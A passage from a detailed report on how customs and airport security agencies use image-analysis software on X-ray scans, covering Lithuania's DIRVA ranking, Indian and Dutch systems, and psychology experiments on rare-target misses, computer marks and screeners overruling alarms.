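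Ranking lets an analyst divide the 30 minutes unequally. An analyst who spends 10 seconds on each of the 50 lowest-ranked wagons uses a little over eight minutes and has 130 seconds left for each of the top ten. Skipping the 50 raises that to 180 seconds, but then nobody looks at five-sixths of the train. It is uncertain how much a ten-second glance would catch, though it might reveal a crude concealment or a load that plainly contradicts its declaration.

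It is unclear whether Lithuanian analysts still open the low-ranked images. Before DIRVA they had to review every image. WTO writes that the ranking now lets them prioritise vehicles "that may require further review or physical inspection", which could be true whether or not they open the rest. An analyst always makes the final decision, but that rule covers only whether to rescan an image and whether to inspect a vehicle. If an analyst had time to review only the 40 highest-ranked wagons on a 60-wagon train, the other 20 would leave without anyone looking at their images, and no one would have broken the rule.

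The annual report gives some reason to think that analysts could open every image. In 2025 Lithuanian Customs X-rayed 76,846 of the 161,758 railway wagons that entered from Russia and Belarus, and 101,728 road vehicles, including every loaded freight vehicle entering the country. That is about 490 scans a day, half the number the WTO describes, because several road crossings to the two countries were closed. The wagons would fill between three and four trains a day, which analysts could read in less than two hours if each train took the full 30 minutes. The work therefore comes in short bursts, and analysts could read the low-ranked images between trains. They might be too late to stop a wagon at Kena, but they could still ask officers to open it further along the line, and they would learn what the ranking had missed.

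There are also reasons to expect the opposite. At the end of 2025 the service had 370 vacant posts and 1,893 staff, so about one post in six was empty. The new scanners at Stasylos and at Kybartai, on the Russian border, will send more images to the same analysts. Managers under that pressure could easily come to treat the lowest-ranked images as optional, without any change to the software.

### India compares the scan with the declaration

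Indian Customs began work on image analysis in 2022, with a team of risk analysts and developers at its National Customs Targeting Centre. Three of its officials, Utpat, Dhamanikar and Vijayakumar (2026), write in *Artificial intelligence-based X-ray image analytics solution* that the service built the system itself from open-source models and designed it to work with any manufacturer's scanner.

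Most of the system's four models test whether the scan matches the paperwork. The first identifies the products in the image and proposes codes for them from India's official list of goods. The second checks whether the load is as uniform as the declared description implies. For example, a container declared as one kind of tile should not show two kinds of texture. The third predicts the container's weight from the density of the declared goods and reports a possible discrepancy. The fourth marks where in the container an object lies, and is based on YOLOv7, a fast, widely used program for finding objects in pictures.

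These comparisons depend on how well the declaration describes the cargo. The officials report that the system helped to find firecrackers in consignments declared as miscellaneous items. Such a vague description gives the uniformity and weight models almost no basis for comparison, so the object detector, the product model or the officer probably spotted the firecrackers. The officials' other examples are cosmetics among garments, and cigarettes in cargo declared as air fresheners. All three involve goods with a recognisable shape or texture, unlike the cocaine that Europol found worked into legitimate materials, which might have the expected texture and density.

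In India, officers read each image using their own expertise and receive the models' results at the same time, then mark the image "suspicious" or "not suspicious". An officer therefore seems to look at every scanned container, whatever the models find. But India scans only the consignments that the Targeting Centre's risk criteria select, so the rest never reach the image models or the officers who read the scans. Lithuania scans every loaded truck coming in and may then use software to reduce the number of scans that officers read. Finding out what happens to unflagged cargo therefore means examining how India selects cargo for scanning and how Lithuania selects scans for officers to read.

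Utpat and colleagues report that performance indicators show better detection and a higher "hit rate", but they give no figures. They define the hit rate as the proportion of the models' predictions that lead officers to discover an irregularity. This measure, also known as positive predictive value, does not count the loaded containers that the models fail to flag, so a program that flagged only the ten most blatant cases a year could score 100 per cent.

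The measure also depends on how India selects cargo for scanning. Only 1.8 per cent of the flags at the invented port were correct. If better targeting raised the prevalence there from one in 1,000 to one in 20, about 49 per cent of the same software's flags would be correct. India's higher figure could reflect better image models, better risk criteria, or both. To separate the two, Indian Customs could run the models on a random sample of containers and compare the results with those for selected containers.

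The officials report mostly practical problems. They lacked training data, the hardware and software were expensive, the models had to fit existing systems, and both models and staff needed training. Images of some objects are so scarce that the article recommends threat image projection, which Sandia also used. India's scanners don't yet produce images in the Unified File Format, a common standard from the World Customs Organization, so the service uses other formats for now.

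### The tasks that agencies hand over first

Dutch Customs had the same shortage of examples. It took part in ACXIS, a European research project from 2013 to 2017 that produced a machine-learning model for detecting threats in sea containers. When the project ended, the partners lost touch and each kept only the component it had built. The Dutch then started again and soon found they had too few images of cargo containing threats, as they recount in WCO News' *Automated detection* (2022). They obtained more by exchanging scans with Australia, Belgium and Brazil.

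That shortage seems to have influenced which tasks came first. Dutch Customs' *Automated X-ray image interpretation* (2023), a set of workshop slides, lists algorithms for the 300 most common goods in containers, six often undervalued items in parcels, pills in post and parcels, and drug-related anomalies in refrigerated containers. Ordinary goods appear in thousands of scans that involve no crime. The machinery and insulation in refrigerated containers are in much the same places each time, so anything added should stand out. The slides also mention an unnamed threat material of "low prevalence" in containers.

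The pill algorithm detects only pills. If it leaves an envelope unmarked, it has found none, but the envelope may still contain a knife or banknotes. An officer who treats the envelope as clean would be relying on a check for other items that nobody has made.

The pill detector can draw a rectangle on the analyst's screen, which can change where the analyst looks, or send a probability score to the risk engine, the software that combines information about a consignment to decide how customs should treat it. An analyst sees the picture when the output is a rectangle, but possibly nobody does when it is a score. In 2023 the Dutch also wanted the option of fully automated, partly automated and human reading in one user interface. That would be convenient, but a manager could then move a stream of parcels from human to automatic reading by changing a setting, without buying a new system that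 somebody outside the agency might ask about.

Britain's Border Force had stored its X-ray images inconsistently across several data structures, so contractors first built an indexed archive, according to a government case study of May 2025, *Increasing automated detection capabilities at the UK border*. Six suppliers then developed three uses for the images. *How Border Force explored AI for freight scanning in just 12 weeks*, by Zaizi, one of the six, describes them. "Vector integrity" looks for false floors and hidden compartments, pattern recognition looks for particular contraband or hidden people, and a third program looks for unusually dense areas, such as a lead panel that blocks the X-rays.

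Staff at several ports tried the software, and Border Force planned to use the work in a business case for wider adoption. The government hopes for fewer false alarms and unnecessary secondary inspections, but the case study gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate to support this. Zaizi lists "minimising manual checks" among the benefits, which could mean shorter checks or scans that no officer sees.

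### Counting overrides

DIRVA stores each case with the algorithm's metrics and a record of users' actions, and staff later add the inspection results. An agency that keeps all three together can count how often analysts agree with the software, how often they override it, and who turns out to be right. An invented month of 15,000 scans, about Lithuania's monthly average in 2025, illustrates these counts.

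| | Analyst orders inspection | Analyst releases |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 100 (30 with undeclared goods) | 200 (contents unknown) |
| Low score | 20 (4 with undeclared goods) | 14,680 (contents unknown) |

Analysts and software agree on 14,780 of the 15,000 scans, or 98.5 per cent, but almost all of these are scans that neither found suspicious. The analysts followed the software on only a third of the 300 scans it scored high. An agency that published only the overall agreement rate would hide how often analysts reject the software's high scores.

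The 20 inspections that analysts ordered despite a low score are the most informative cases in the table. Four of them found something, a lower success rate than for the high scores but far from negligible. Results like that would strongly support continuing to open low-ranked images. If such inspections almost never found anything over a year or two, the case for reading every image would be weaker.

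The 200 high scores that analysts dismissed are harder to judge. If the analysts were right to dismiss all of them, only 30 of the 300 high scores were correct, or 10 per cent. If they were wrong about all of them, 230 were correct, or 77 per cent. Even a complete log cannot narrow that range, because nobody opened those vehicles. To narrow it, officers would have to inspect some of the dismissed cases at random. India's hit rate is also ambiguous. In this example, it would be 10 per cent if it counts all of the models' alerts and 30 per cent if it counts only those that officers followed up.

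Agreement has another weakness as evidence, because the analysts saw the score before they decided. They may have reached the same conclusion independently or gone along with the software. Agencies could distinguish the two by hiding the score on a sample of scans until the analyst has recorded a finding, then counting how many findings change once the score appears. In India the models' results arrive while the officer is reading the image, so the "suspicious" marks alone cannot show what the officer would have thought without those results.

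Very little of this is public. Lithuanian Customs publishes its scan totals, but its report for 2025 doesn't count high scores, overrides, or finds that followed a DIRVA ranking. The system was new that year, so later reports may have more. The report lists DIRVA among five new methods of data analysis, and the number of such methods introduced is one of its performance indicators. Utpat and colleagues give neither the number of alerts nor the number that officers rejected. The WTO describes DIRVA's logging as a way to review decisions and monitor the algorithms, but gives no totals. If DIRVA logs when a user opens an image, Lithuanian Customs could count how many low-ranked scans its analysts look at.

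Seizure totals would be a poor substitute for these counts. In 2025, 81 per cent of Lithuania's cigarette smuggling cases came from criminal intelligence, so a good or bad year for informants could easily hide any effect of DIRVA. The locations of the seizures may be more useful. Officers intercepted about 70 per cent of the seized tobacco inside the country, not at the border. Some of it may have entered by routes without a scanner, but if analysts can trace a load to a particular truck or wagon, they could retrieve the stored scan and check what score it received and whether anyone opened the vehicle.

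## Experiments on what a computer's mark does to visual search

Nobody can tell from Lithuania's logs what an analyst would have decided without DIRVA's score, and for most wagons nobody knows what was inside. In a laboratory, psychologists know which images contain a target, and they can choose which ones the software marks. They have run many experiments of this kind with mammograms, luggage X-rays and artificial pictures. Most participants were students, and the professionals were radiologists or airport baggage screeners. None of the experiments described here included cargo analysts.

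### People miss more targets when targets are rare

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without software. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked 12 people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of other objects. Participants missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 per cent when one image in 10 did, and 30 per cent when one in 100 did. In 2007 Wolfe's laboratory repeated the experiment with realistic X-rays of bags, and participants missed 20 per cent of targets when half of the bags contained one and 46 per cent when one bag in 50 did.

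Contraband in cargo is much rarer than that. Laboratories seldom test such low rates, since at 0.1 per cent a participant would have to view 20,000 images to meet 20 targets. The game Airport Scanner comes closer because it has so many players. They look for 78 illegal items in bags, 30 of which each appear less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Players found 27 per cent of those, compared with 92 per cent of the items that appear more than 1 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

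Training does not remove the effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, had newly trained American screeners look for guns, knives and bombs in five sets of X-rays. Threats were common in the fourth set and scarce in the others. The screeners did better on the fourth set, and Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* reports that the improvement carried over to the fifth. Experienced readers also miss rare targets. In a clinical test that Kunar (2022) describes in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, researchers slipped a mammogram with a cancer into the normal workload, and trained readers missed the cancer 30 per cent of the time.

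Most of the effect occurs because people want more evidence before they say that a target is present, and give up sooner on images where they have found nothing. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) still gives this account. A few misses occur when someone who has pressed "no" hundreds of times presses it again by mistake, but Kunar notes that the effect persists when participants can correct their last answer.

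Signal detection theory, the source of the d′ measure in Dixon's experiment, explains why people might raise their standard of evidence. Suppose each image gives the reader a single impression of how suspicious it looks. Images with a target look more suspicious on average, by d′ standard deviations, but the two groups overlap, so the reader needs a cut-off for saying yes. To make as few errors as possible, the reader should put the cut-off ln((1 − p)/p)/d′ standard deviations above the midpoint between the two averages, where p is the prevalence. When p is 50 per cent, this distance is zero. The table compares Wolfe's 2005 results with those calculated for a reader whose d′ is 3.

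| Prevalence | Misses in Wolfe's experiment | Misses by the calculated reader | False alarms by the calculated reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | not tested | 79% | 0.007% |

The calculated reader misses more rare targets than Wolfe's participants did, so the participants were not too cautious by a standard that treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Few customs agencies would accept that standard. If a miss were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the best cut-off at a prevalence of 0.1 per cent would return to the midpoint, and the calculated reader would refer about 7 per cent of innocent loads. CBP's portal readers referred about half a per cent of cars. A port that cannot search many more vehicles than that pushes its readers towards a high cut-off, even if it tells them that catching drugs is important.

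The table leaves out the second change, which is that people stop searching early. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of work on baggage screening, describes eye-tracking experiments in which people looked at fewer objects per image as targets became rarer. An officer who never looks at the container's floor will miss what is in it, whatever cut-off the officer uses. Telling people to try harder is unlikely to help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have "surprisingly little voluntary control" over how they search for rare things.

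### Correct marks, misplaced marks and no marks

Software that marks images could offset these misses by showing people where to look. Kunar tested this in 2022 with two groups of 20 volunteers from the University of Warwick's participant pool, aged about 19 on average, who had never been trained to read mammograms. In each condition they saw 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer that Kunar had copied from another image. The software's mark was a red box about a centimetre wide on an image of roughly 11 by 19 centimetres, and Kunar decided where it would be right and wrong.

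| | Images with cancer | Images without cancer | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box on the cancer | 60 | none | 100% |
| Box somewhere else | 20 | 225 | 8.2% |
| No box | 20 | 675 | 2.9% |

When the boxes appeared with the mammogram, participants in the second group missed 6 per cent of the cancers inside a box and 29 per cent of cancers overall. They must therefore have missed between 40 and 64 per cent of the other cancers, depending on whether Kunar's average weights the three kinds of image equally or by how many there were of each. Participants missed the most cancers when there was no box at all.

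People would have missed some of those cancers without any software, so these rates alone do not show that the boxes did harm. Kunar and her colleagues had compared searches with and without software in earlier experiments. Participants found more cancers with a correct mark than without any software, but missed many more when the mark was in the wrong place or absent. Kunar attributes the extra misses to over-reliance on the software.

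Some of this reliance is reasonable. In Kunar's experiment, only 2.9 per cent of the images without a box contained a cancer, compared with 10 per cent of all images. A participant who noticed this had good reason to think a cancer was less likely in an image without a box, and psychologists have produced the low-prevalence effect with cues to a target's likelihood alone. At the invented port, contraband is about a tenth as common in unflagged containers as in containers generally. Better software would make it even rarer there, and officers would probably become worse at finding what the software had missed.

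A misplaced box gives people much less reason to relax. Of the 245 images with a misplaced box, 20 (8.2 per cent) had a cancer elsewhere. Someone who rejected the box therefore had almost as much reason to search the rest of the image as before seeing any box, but participants missed many of these cancers.

### Being drawn to the mark and stopping early

A misplaced mark can cause a miss by drawing the reader's eyes to the wrong place, or by leading the reader to check the mark, find nothing and move on to the next image. An agency could make the mark less conspicuous to reduce the first problem, but that might not reduce the second.

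There is good evidence that marks attract the eye. AuntMinnieEurope's *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (2015) reported on a British eye-tracking study of CT colonography (CT scans of the bowel), in which marks drew radiologists' attention to polyps sooner. But the radiologists also spent longer on the scans, which would be unexpected if the marks made them stop searching early. They may have been more conscientious than students, or may have spent the extra time on the marks and still left other parts of the bowel unexamined.

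Most of the evidence that people stop searching early comes from laboratory participants. In an eye-tracking experiment that Kunar describes, Drew and colleagues asked people to find a letter T among Ls, and incorrect marks did more harm when the Ts were rare. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) cites eye-tracking work by Drew as a sign that people stop searching early when a mark is wrong. The paper attributes this to the mark's relevance, and not only to how noticeable it is. If that is right, people may search less thoroughly as they come to trust the software.

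*Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?* (Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues, 2019) most clearly separates the effect of seeing a mark from the effect of expecting one. Non-experts searched an image unaided and then searched it again with marks, as in breast screening. According to Kunar, their eyes covered less of the image during the first search than when they worked without any software. No marks had appeared yet to draw their eyes away, so they seem to have searched less because they expected the software to catch what they missed.

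Marks can also affect how people judge something they have already found. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023), participants were more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless lump when the software had marked another place. They had already seen the cancer, so searching the whole image would not have prevented the mistake. The result did not appear in all of the laboratory's experiments. If it holds for cargo, an analyst who notices an odd patch in a container's wall might dismiss it as a repair because the software has marked something in the load instead.

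### From mammograms to containers

The problem could be worse with container scans. They show a bigger and far more cluttered space than these images, so an analyst who stops early leaves more unexamined. Kunar placed her cancers where they were easy to recognise once somebody looked straight at them. In a container, dense cargo may cover the contraband, and an analyst may have to compare a shape with the declaration to interpret it. Cargo analysts are therefore likely to make more errors of judgement than Kunar's participants, in addition to errors of search.

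Other differences suggest the opposite. Participants in the second experiment took an average of 1.25 seconds to give their first answer, whereas a Lithuanian analyst reading a whole train alone has about 30 seconds per wagon. Analysts also have papers to consult, and missing something may harm their careers. In the first experiment, participants raised false alarms on 30 per cent of images without cancer when the boxes appeared automatically, a rate no port could handle. Analysts who refer half a per cent of vehicles must be using a far stricter cut-off, so they may be quicker to reject a mark. Cargo analysts probably search unmarked areas less thoroughly too, but we cannot predict from these experiments how many more loads they would miss.

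### Reading the scan before the mark appears

One remedy is to hide the mark until the reader has given an answer. The US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to read a mammogram first alone and then with the software's marks. Kunar's second group tried both arrangements, and their overall miss rate was 21 per cent when the boxes appeared afterwards and 29 per cent when they appeared from the start. False alarms did not increase significantly. Most of the benefit came from images with a misplaced box. Du-Crow's participants may have searched less thoroughly on the first pass, but in Kunar's experiment the second look more than made up for any such loss.

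However, participants missed 11 per cent of correctly marked cancers when the box appeared after a first search and 6 per cent when it was there from the start. Kunar suggests that some had already made up their minds and dismissed a box that conflicted with their decision. Participants spent only about half a second on the second look, so they were hardly searching again.

Kunar recommends this order for all clinics, but its advantage depends on how often the software is right. Her boxes marked only 60 per cent of the cancers correctly. If software marked 90 per cent of targets correctly and people kept the same miss rates for each kind of image, they would miss roughly 9 to 12 per cent of targets with marks from the start and 12 to 14 per cent with marks afterwards. The two arrangements would have equal miss rates if the software marked somewhere between 74 and 85 per cent of targets correctly.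 This is a rough calculation, since people would probably rely more on better software, but the order that worked best for Kunar may not work best for a port with an accurate program.

Hiding the computer's mark until the analyst has given a first answer would also give a port a record of independent judgements, which Lithuania's logs lack. But the analyst would have to open every scan, which would rule out the large savings in reading time that CBP hopes for.

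Making the marks optional worked less well. Kunar's first group could ask for the software's opinion after giving their own, but did so on only 34 per cent of images, and about as often when there was no cancer as when there was one. They missed 32 per cent of cancers, compared with 26 per cent when the boxes appeared automatically, although their false alarms fell from 30 to 17 per cent. Wiczorek's participants had also made too little use of a good cue.

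### Showing a score instead of a box

A box looks the same whether the evidence for it is strong or only just meets the software's threshold for marking. A score, or a colour that deepens with the strength of the evidence, shows the difference. This could help an analyst decide how carefully to search each marked place, and it might make the software seem less like an authority on where contraband is.

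Experiments that varied what participants were told about the software bear on this indirectly. Kunar and Watson found that describing the benefits or drawbacks of the marks beforehand made no difference. In two further experiments, including one with rarer cancers, they gave a stronger warning about the software's mistakes, and participants relied on the software less. *The message matters* (2024), which tested written messages in place of boxes, interprets that result as showing that people search more exhaustively when they think the software is less accurate. A graded score could serve as a reminder on every image that the software can be wrong, but laboratory participants finish within hours, while an analyst might see the same reminder for years and stop noticing it.

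Scores could also mislead. An analyst might trust a score of 90 per cent more than a box, even if the score has not been adjusted for how rare contraband is and the real chance of finding any is only 0.9 per cent. Showing the adjusted figure might instead lead the analyst to ignore one of the day's most suspicious containers. A rank, such as "third of today's 1,000 scans", avoids both problems, although an analyst could still take a low rank as permission not to look. For unmarked contraband, the useful test would be whether people search the low-scoring parts of an image more thoroughly than they search the space outside a box.

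### Inserting artificial threats

Airports already use threat image projection to make threats less rare for their screeners. The system usually adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to 1 to 4 per cent of bag images, and shows the screener at once whether a reported threat was artificial. It also records the screener's hit rate. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined four years of these records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million inserted images.

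Their results support it as a way to measure performance. Screeners who found more of the artificial threats also did better in nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which testers tried to carry real prohibited items past them. About 100 inserted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score affects somebody's job. They use the Spearman–Brown formula, in which making a test k times as long changes its reliability from r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). A screener would therefore need about 170 images for a reliability of 0.8 and nearly 390 for 0.9.

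A customs service would take much longer than an airport to collect 170 artificial threats per analyst. Lithuanian Customs takes about 490 scans a day, so at the airport's insertion rate of 2.9 per cent it would insert about 14 artificial threats a day. If 20 analysts shared them equally, each would need about eight months to reach 170. The service could use a higher rate, which would mean more interruptions, or judge the team's performance instead of each person's.

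The evidence that inserted threats cure the low-prevalence effect is weaker. An insertion rate of 2.9 per cent makes targets less rare but still uncommon, and Wolfe's participants missed almost half of the targets in X-rayed bags when prevalence was 2 per cent. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe's group tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, and they also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen.

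*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) reports a better result from a method much like threat image projection. Participants looked for a rare T among Ls, and the experimenters added known targets throughout the task and gave feedback on them, which reduced misses. But when participants looked for two rare letters, they improved most on the one that the experimenters had inserted more often. A library made up mostly of gun images may therefore do little to help an analyst find cocaine hidden in a container's floor, and an agency would have to keep adding images of new hiding places as smugglers change their methods.

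Agencies that use marking software must also choose when to insert the artificial threat. If they insert it before the software analyses the scan, the software may mark it, and the test measures how well the analyst and software work together. To learn what analysts find when the software misses something, they need to insert the threat after the analysis, so that it appears without a mark. An agency could run a version of Kunar's experiment with real cargo analysts and containers by comparing each analyst's hit rate on marked and unmarked threats.

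Agencies could also change the question analysts answer. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, participants had to point out the item most like a target in every image, whether or not the image contained one. In three experiments with 41, 40 and 44 adults, this greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect without any training. An analyst could click on the most suspicious place in each scan before deciding whether to refer the scan. Even a "no" would then require searching the scan, although a hurried analyst could click anywhere. Somebody would still have to decide which places justified opening a container.

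## Airport screeners: an alarm shown to a person or an alarm that decides

Airports have already used both designs that customs agencies are choosing between. Many cabin-bag scanners contain an explosives detector, software that raises an alarm when part of an X-ray image could show explosive material. Under *on-screen alarm resolution*, the software draws a red frame on the image and the screener decides whether the bag needs a further search. Under *automated decision*, the alarm automatically sends the bag to secondary search, where another officer swabs it for traces of explosive or opens it.

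Screeners look at the images under both arrangements because they also have to find guns and knives. Under automated decision, the software can therefore order an inspection but cannot clear a bag. By 2021 most countries that used these detectors had chosen automated decision, according to *Science & Security* (2021), the newsletter of the Zurich research centre CASRA. Some kept on-screen resolution, in which the screener judges the alarm, because the detectors raised so many false alarms. Typical machines then had hit rates of 80 to 90 per cent and false-alarm rates of about 20 per cent. Those rates are now out of date, but the experiments on how screeners respond to alarms are still useful because the researchers simulated the detectors and chose their error rates.

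### Taking away the screener's veto

The closest comparison of the two designs is *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues, 2018). The researchers tested on-screen resolution, where the screener judges the alarm; automated decision, where the alarm is final; and screening without a detector. They ran two experiments with working screeners at two international airports, who differed in experience and familiarity with such aids. Automated decision gave the best detection but slightly more false alarms. The researchers judged the increase acceptable for an airport and advised regulators to consider the design.

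The detector's benefit depended on what the screeners were looking for. A complete bomb has a power source, a trigger, a detonator and a charge, usually joined by wires, and trained screeners can learn to recognise these parts. A bare explosive has only the charge, which often looks like a harmless lump of organic material. Experienced screeners were already good at finding complete bombs without the detector, but those with less than a year's experience found more with its help.

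The case for automated decisions is stronger for bare explosives. In his doctoral thesis, *Human factors in X-ray image inspection of passenger Baggage*, Sterchi (2019) reports that the detector improved detection of bare explosives only when screeners could not overrule it.

### The cry-wolf effect

After many false alarms, people may start to ignore true ones, which psychologists call the *cry-wolf effect*. In *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (2020), Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger tested how this effect varies with the detector in an experiment with 122 screeners. They simulated a detector typical of the time, one with fewer false alarms, and one that was active for only a quarter of bags. Screeners resolved the alarms from all three on screen.

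| Simulated detector | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that were correct | Share of alarms that screeners followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Active for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

The last two columns are very similar. Screeners would produce roughly these figures if they learned how often the detector was right and followed about that share of its alarms at random. They would also produce them if they accepted every true alarm and rejected every false one. The overall share of alarms that people follow therefore cannot show whether they are ignoring true ones.

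The true alarms alone provide better evidence. With the typical detector, screeners dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, so they found fewer than the detector would have found by itself. With complete bombs, they relied on their own judgement and found 79 to 88 per cent across the three conditions, even when the detector caught only 21 per cent.

Dismissing alarms also had a benefit. Screeners rejected most of the typical detector's false alarms, and sent about as many innocent bags for a search as screeners whose detector raised a quarter as many false alarms. They followed true alarms more often than false ones, so their dismissals were not random.

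CASRA recommends that if fewer than half of a detector's alarms are correct, airports should send every alarmed bag to secondary search, either by instructing screeners to do so or by having the machine do it. This makes sense at an airport even though most of these alarms are false, because a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft and a bag search is fairly quick. CASRA cites computer simulations in which a checkpoint could search 5 per cent of bags without extra staff. A port that opened 5 per cent of its containers would need far more labour.

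Explosives were also more common in the experiment than at real checkpoints. The table's figures imply that about 9 per cent of the experiment's images contained one, compared with 1 to 2 per cent at a checkpoint, where nearly all are artificial threats and covert tests. At the checkpoint rate, only 4 to 8 per cent of the typical detector's alarms would be correct. If screeners follow fewer alarms as the share of correct ones falls, they could dismiss a larger share of true alarms at work than they did in the experiment.

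### The same alarms on harder images

A screener may dismiss a true alarm because earlier alarms were false, or because the marked object looks harmless. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, help separate these explanations. They recruited 100 screeners at one airport and showed each screener 384 images, for up to 15 seconds per image. Sixteen images contained a bomb built into a laptop or another electrical device. One group saw these devices in separate trays, a second saw them inside packed bags, and a third saw them in trays without help from a detector.

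Both groups with a detector received the same number of alarms, 12 true and 34 false. The researchers had told them the detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate and let them practise with feedback.

| | Devices in trays | Devices in bags |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| False alarms dismissed | 87% | 92% |
| Bombs missed when there was no alarm | 60% | 82% |

The second group dismissed more of the true alarms, but both groups had equally many false alarms, so false alarms alone cannot explain the difference. The second group had a harder image to judge. Past false alarms may still have lowered compliance in both groups, but reducing false alarms would not by itself help a screener recognise a bomb inside a water kettle. Screeners' answers to a trust questionnaire were not significantly related to how often they followed the detector, so training that only tries to build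 trust may not help much either.

The detector alone would have caught 75 per cent of the bombs. Screeners who could overrule it caught roughly half when the devices were in trays and about 40 per cent when in bags. If every alarm had led to a successful search, and screeners had read the other images as they did, the totals would have been about 85 and 80 per cent respectively. The study therefore recommends sending every alarmed bag to secondary search.

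The group with trays still found more bombs with the detector than the group without one did. On-screen resolution can be an improvement for an agency that has no software and still waste much of the software's benefit.

### Alarms in the wrong place

Screeners did much better in a later experiment with more recognisable bombs. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, analysed results from 99 screeners who each judged 534 images of cabin bags. The simulated detector again caught 75 per cent of the bombs, leaving 16 of the 64 without an alarm, but screeners who could overrule it found between 90 and 93 per cent, depending on the condition. Even if every bomb they missed was one of those 16, they found at least 60 per cent of the unmarked bombs, compared with 18 to 40 per cent in the 2022 experiment.

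The study mainly tested how a false explosives alarm affects the search for other weapons. In one condition, all 32 false alarms fell on harmless bags. In another, they all fell on bags that held a gun or a knife outside the red frame, and in a third they were evenly split. Screeners missed more knives when the frames were in the wrong place, a difference of about 8 percentage points across the conditions. Misplaced frames had less effect on finding guns, which are easier to recognise.

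Misplaced frames affected screeners even though they recognised most of them as wrong. If alarms automatically sent bags to an officer, a misplaced alarm would instead help to find the knife, because the officer could search the whole bag.

CASRA's *Science & Security* (2017) reports a similar effect among customs staff looking at container scans. The study was part of ACXIS, the European project that Dutch Customs had joined. It tested 46 employees of Dutch Customs and 21 of the Swiss customs administration before and after four months of training. During the training, some worked with software alarms and others without. A quarter of the test images contained cigarettes, weapons or imitation narcotics. The alarms had a hit rate of 75 per cent, and half of all alarms were correct. Experts placed them by hand because the algorithms were still in development.

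Alarms for particular goods in the freight improved detection without raising the false-alarm rate, and they helped most with guns, which were small and easy to overlook. Staff whose alarms marked anomalies in the container's structure found more goods hidden there but missed more goods in the freight. CASRA suggests that these alarms drew their attention away from the freight. The result supports the concern from laboratory experiments that marking one part of an image can make people search the rest less well.

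Automatic referral would solve this problem at a port only if officers searched the whole container. If they unloaded it to reach a suspicious floor, they would probably find cigarettes in the freight, but if they only drilled into the floor at the marked spot, they would miss them, as the image reader had.

### When a person improves on the machine

In the airport experiments, screeners and software together beat the software alone on recognisable bombs but did worse than it on bombs inside electronics. Research on other tasks has found similarly mixed results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, software alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07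 to 0.39).

People and software together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the software, but worse than the software alone when the software was better. Combining them led to losses in tasks that involved making decisions and significantly greater gains in tasks that involved creating content. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task are better at judging when to override the software.

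This average is only a weak guide for a particular port, because the experiments covered many kinds of task and varied widely in design. They were also published between January 2020 and June 2023, so much of the software they tested is out of date. As software improves, it will beat people on more tasks, and letting people overrule it may then do more harm. But customs officers do not rely on the scan alone, so an agency needs to compare them with the software on each kind of contraband and give them their usual paperwork when it does.

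An agency could also keep the officer's veto but restrict how officers use it. The US Transportation Security Administration has a set protocol for resolving alarms on screen, according to an older National Academies report. *Airport security X-ray screening of hold baggage* (Hättenschwiler, Merks and Schwaninger, 2018), a conference paper that was not peer reviewed, concludes that such a protocol could further improve detection with three-dimensional images. A port might require officers to name the innocent object that explains a flag before dismissing the flag. An officer could do this quickly for an engine block, but would have to order a search if the image showed a lump they couldn't identify.

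Newer airport scanners may change the balance again. FHNW's *Artificial intelligence for more efficient airport security checks*, an article from a Swiss university, describes machines that combine computed tomography (three-dimensional X-ray images) and explosives detection with neural networks that also use shape to recognise other prohibited items. The 2025 explosives study, submitted in 2023, still says only that tomography could soon have false-alarm rates below 5 per cent. CASRA's *Experiment on how APIDS affect image analysis* (2025) announced that the centre had tracked screeners' eyes with and without automatic detection of guns and knives, and would publish the findings after analysing the data.

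Most of this airport evidence comes from one network of researchers. Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, co-authored the experiments from 2018, 2020, 2022 and 2025. Their results support one another, but experiments by an unconnected group would make a stronger case for changing the rules at a port.

### Opening 5,085 containers or 572

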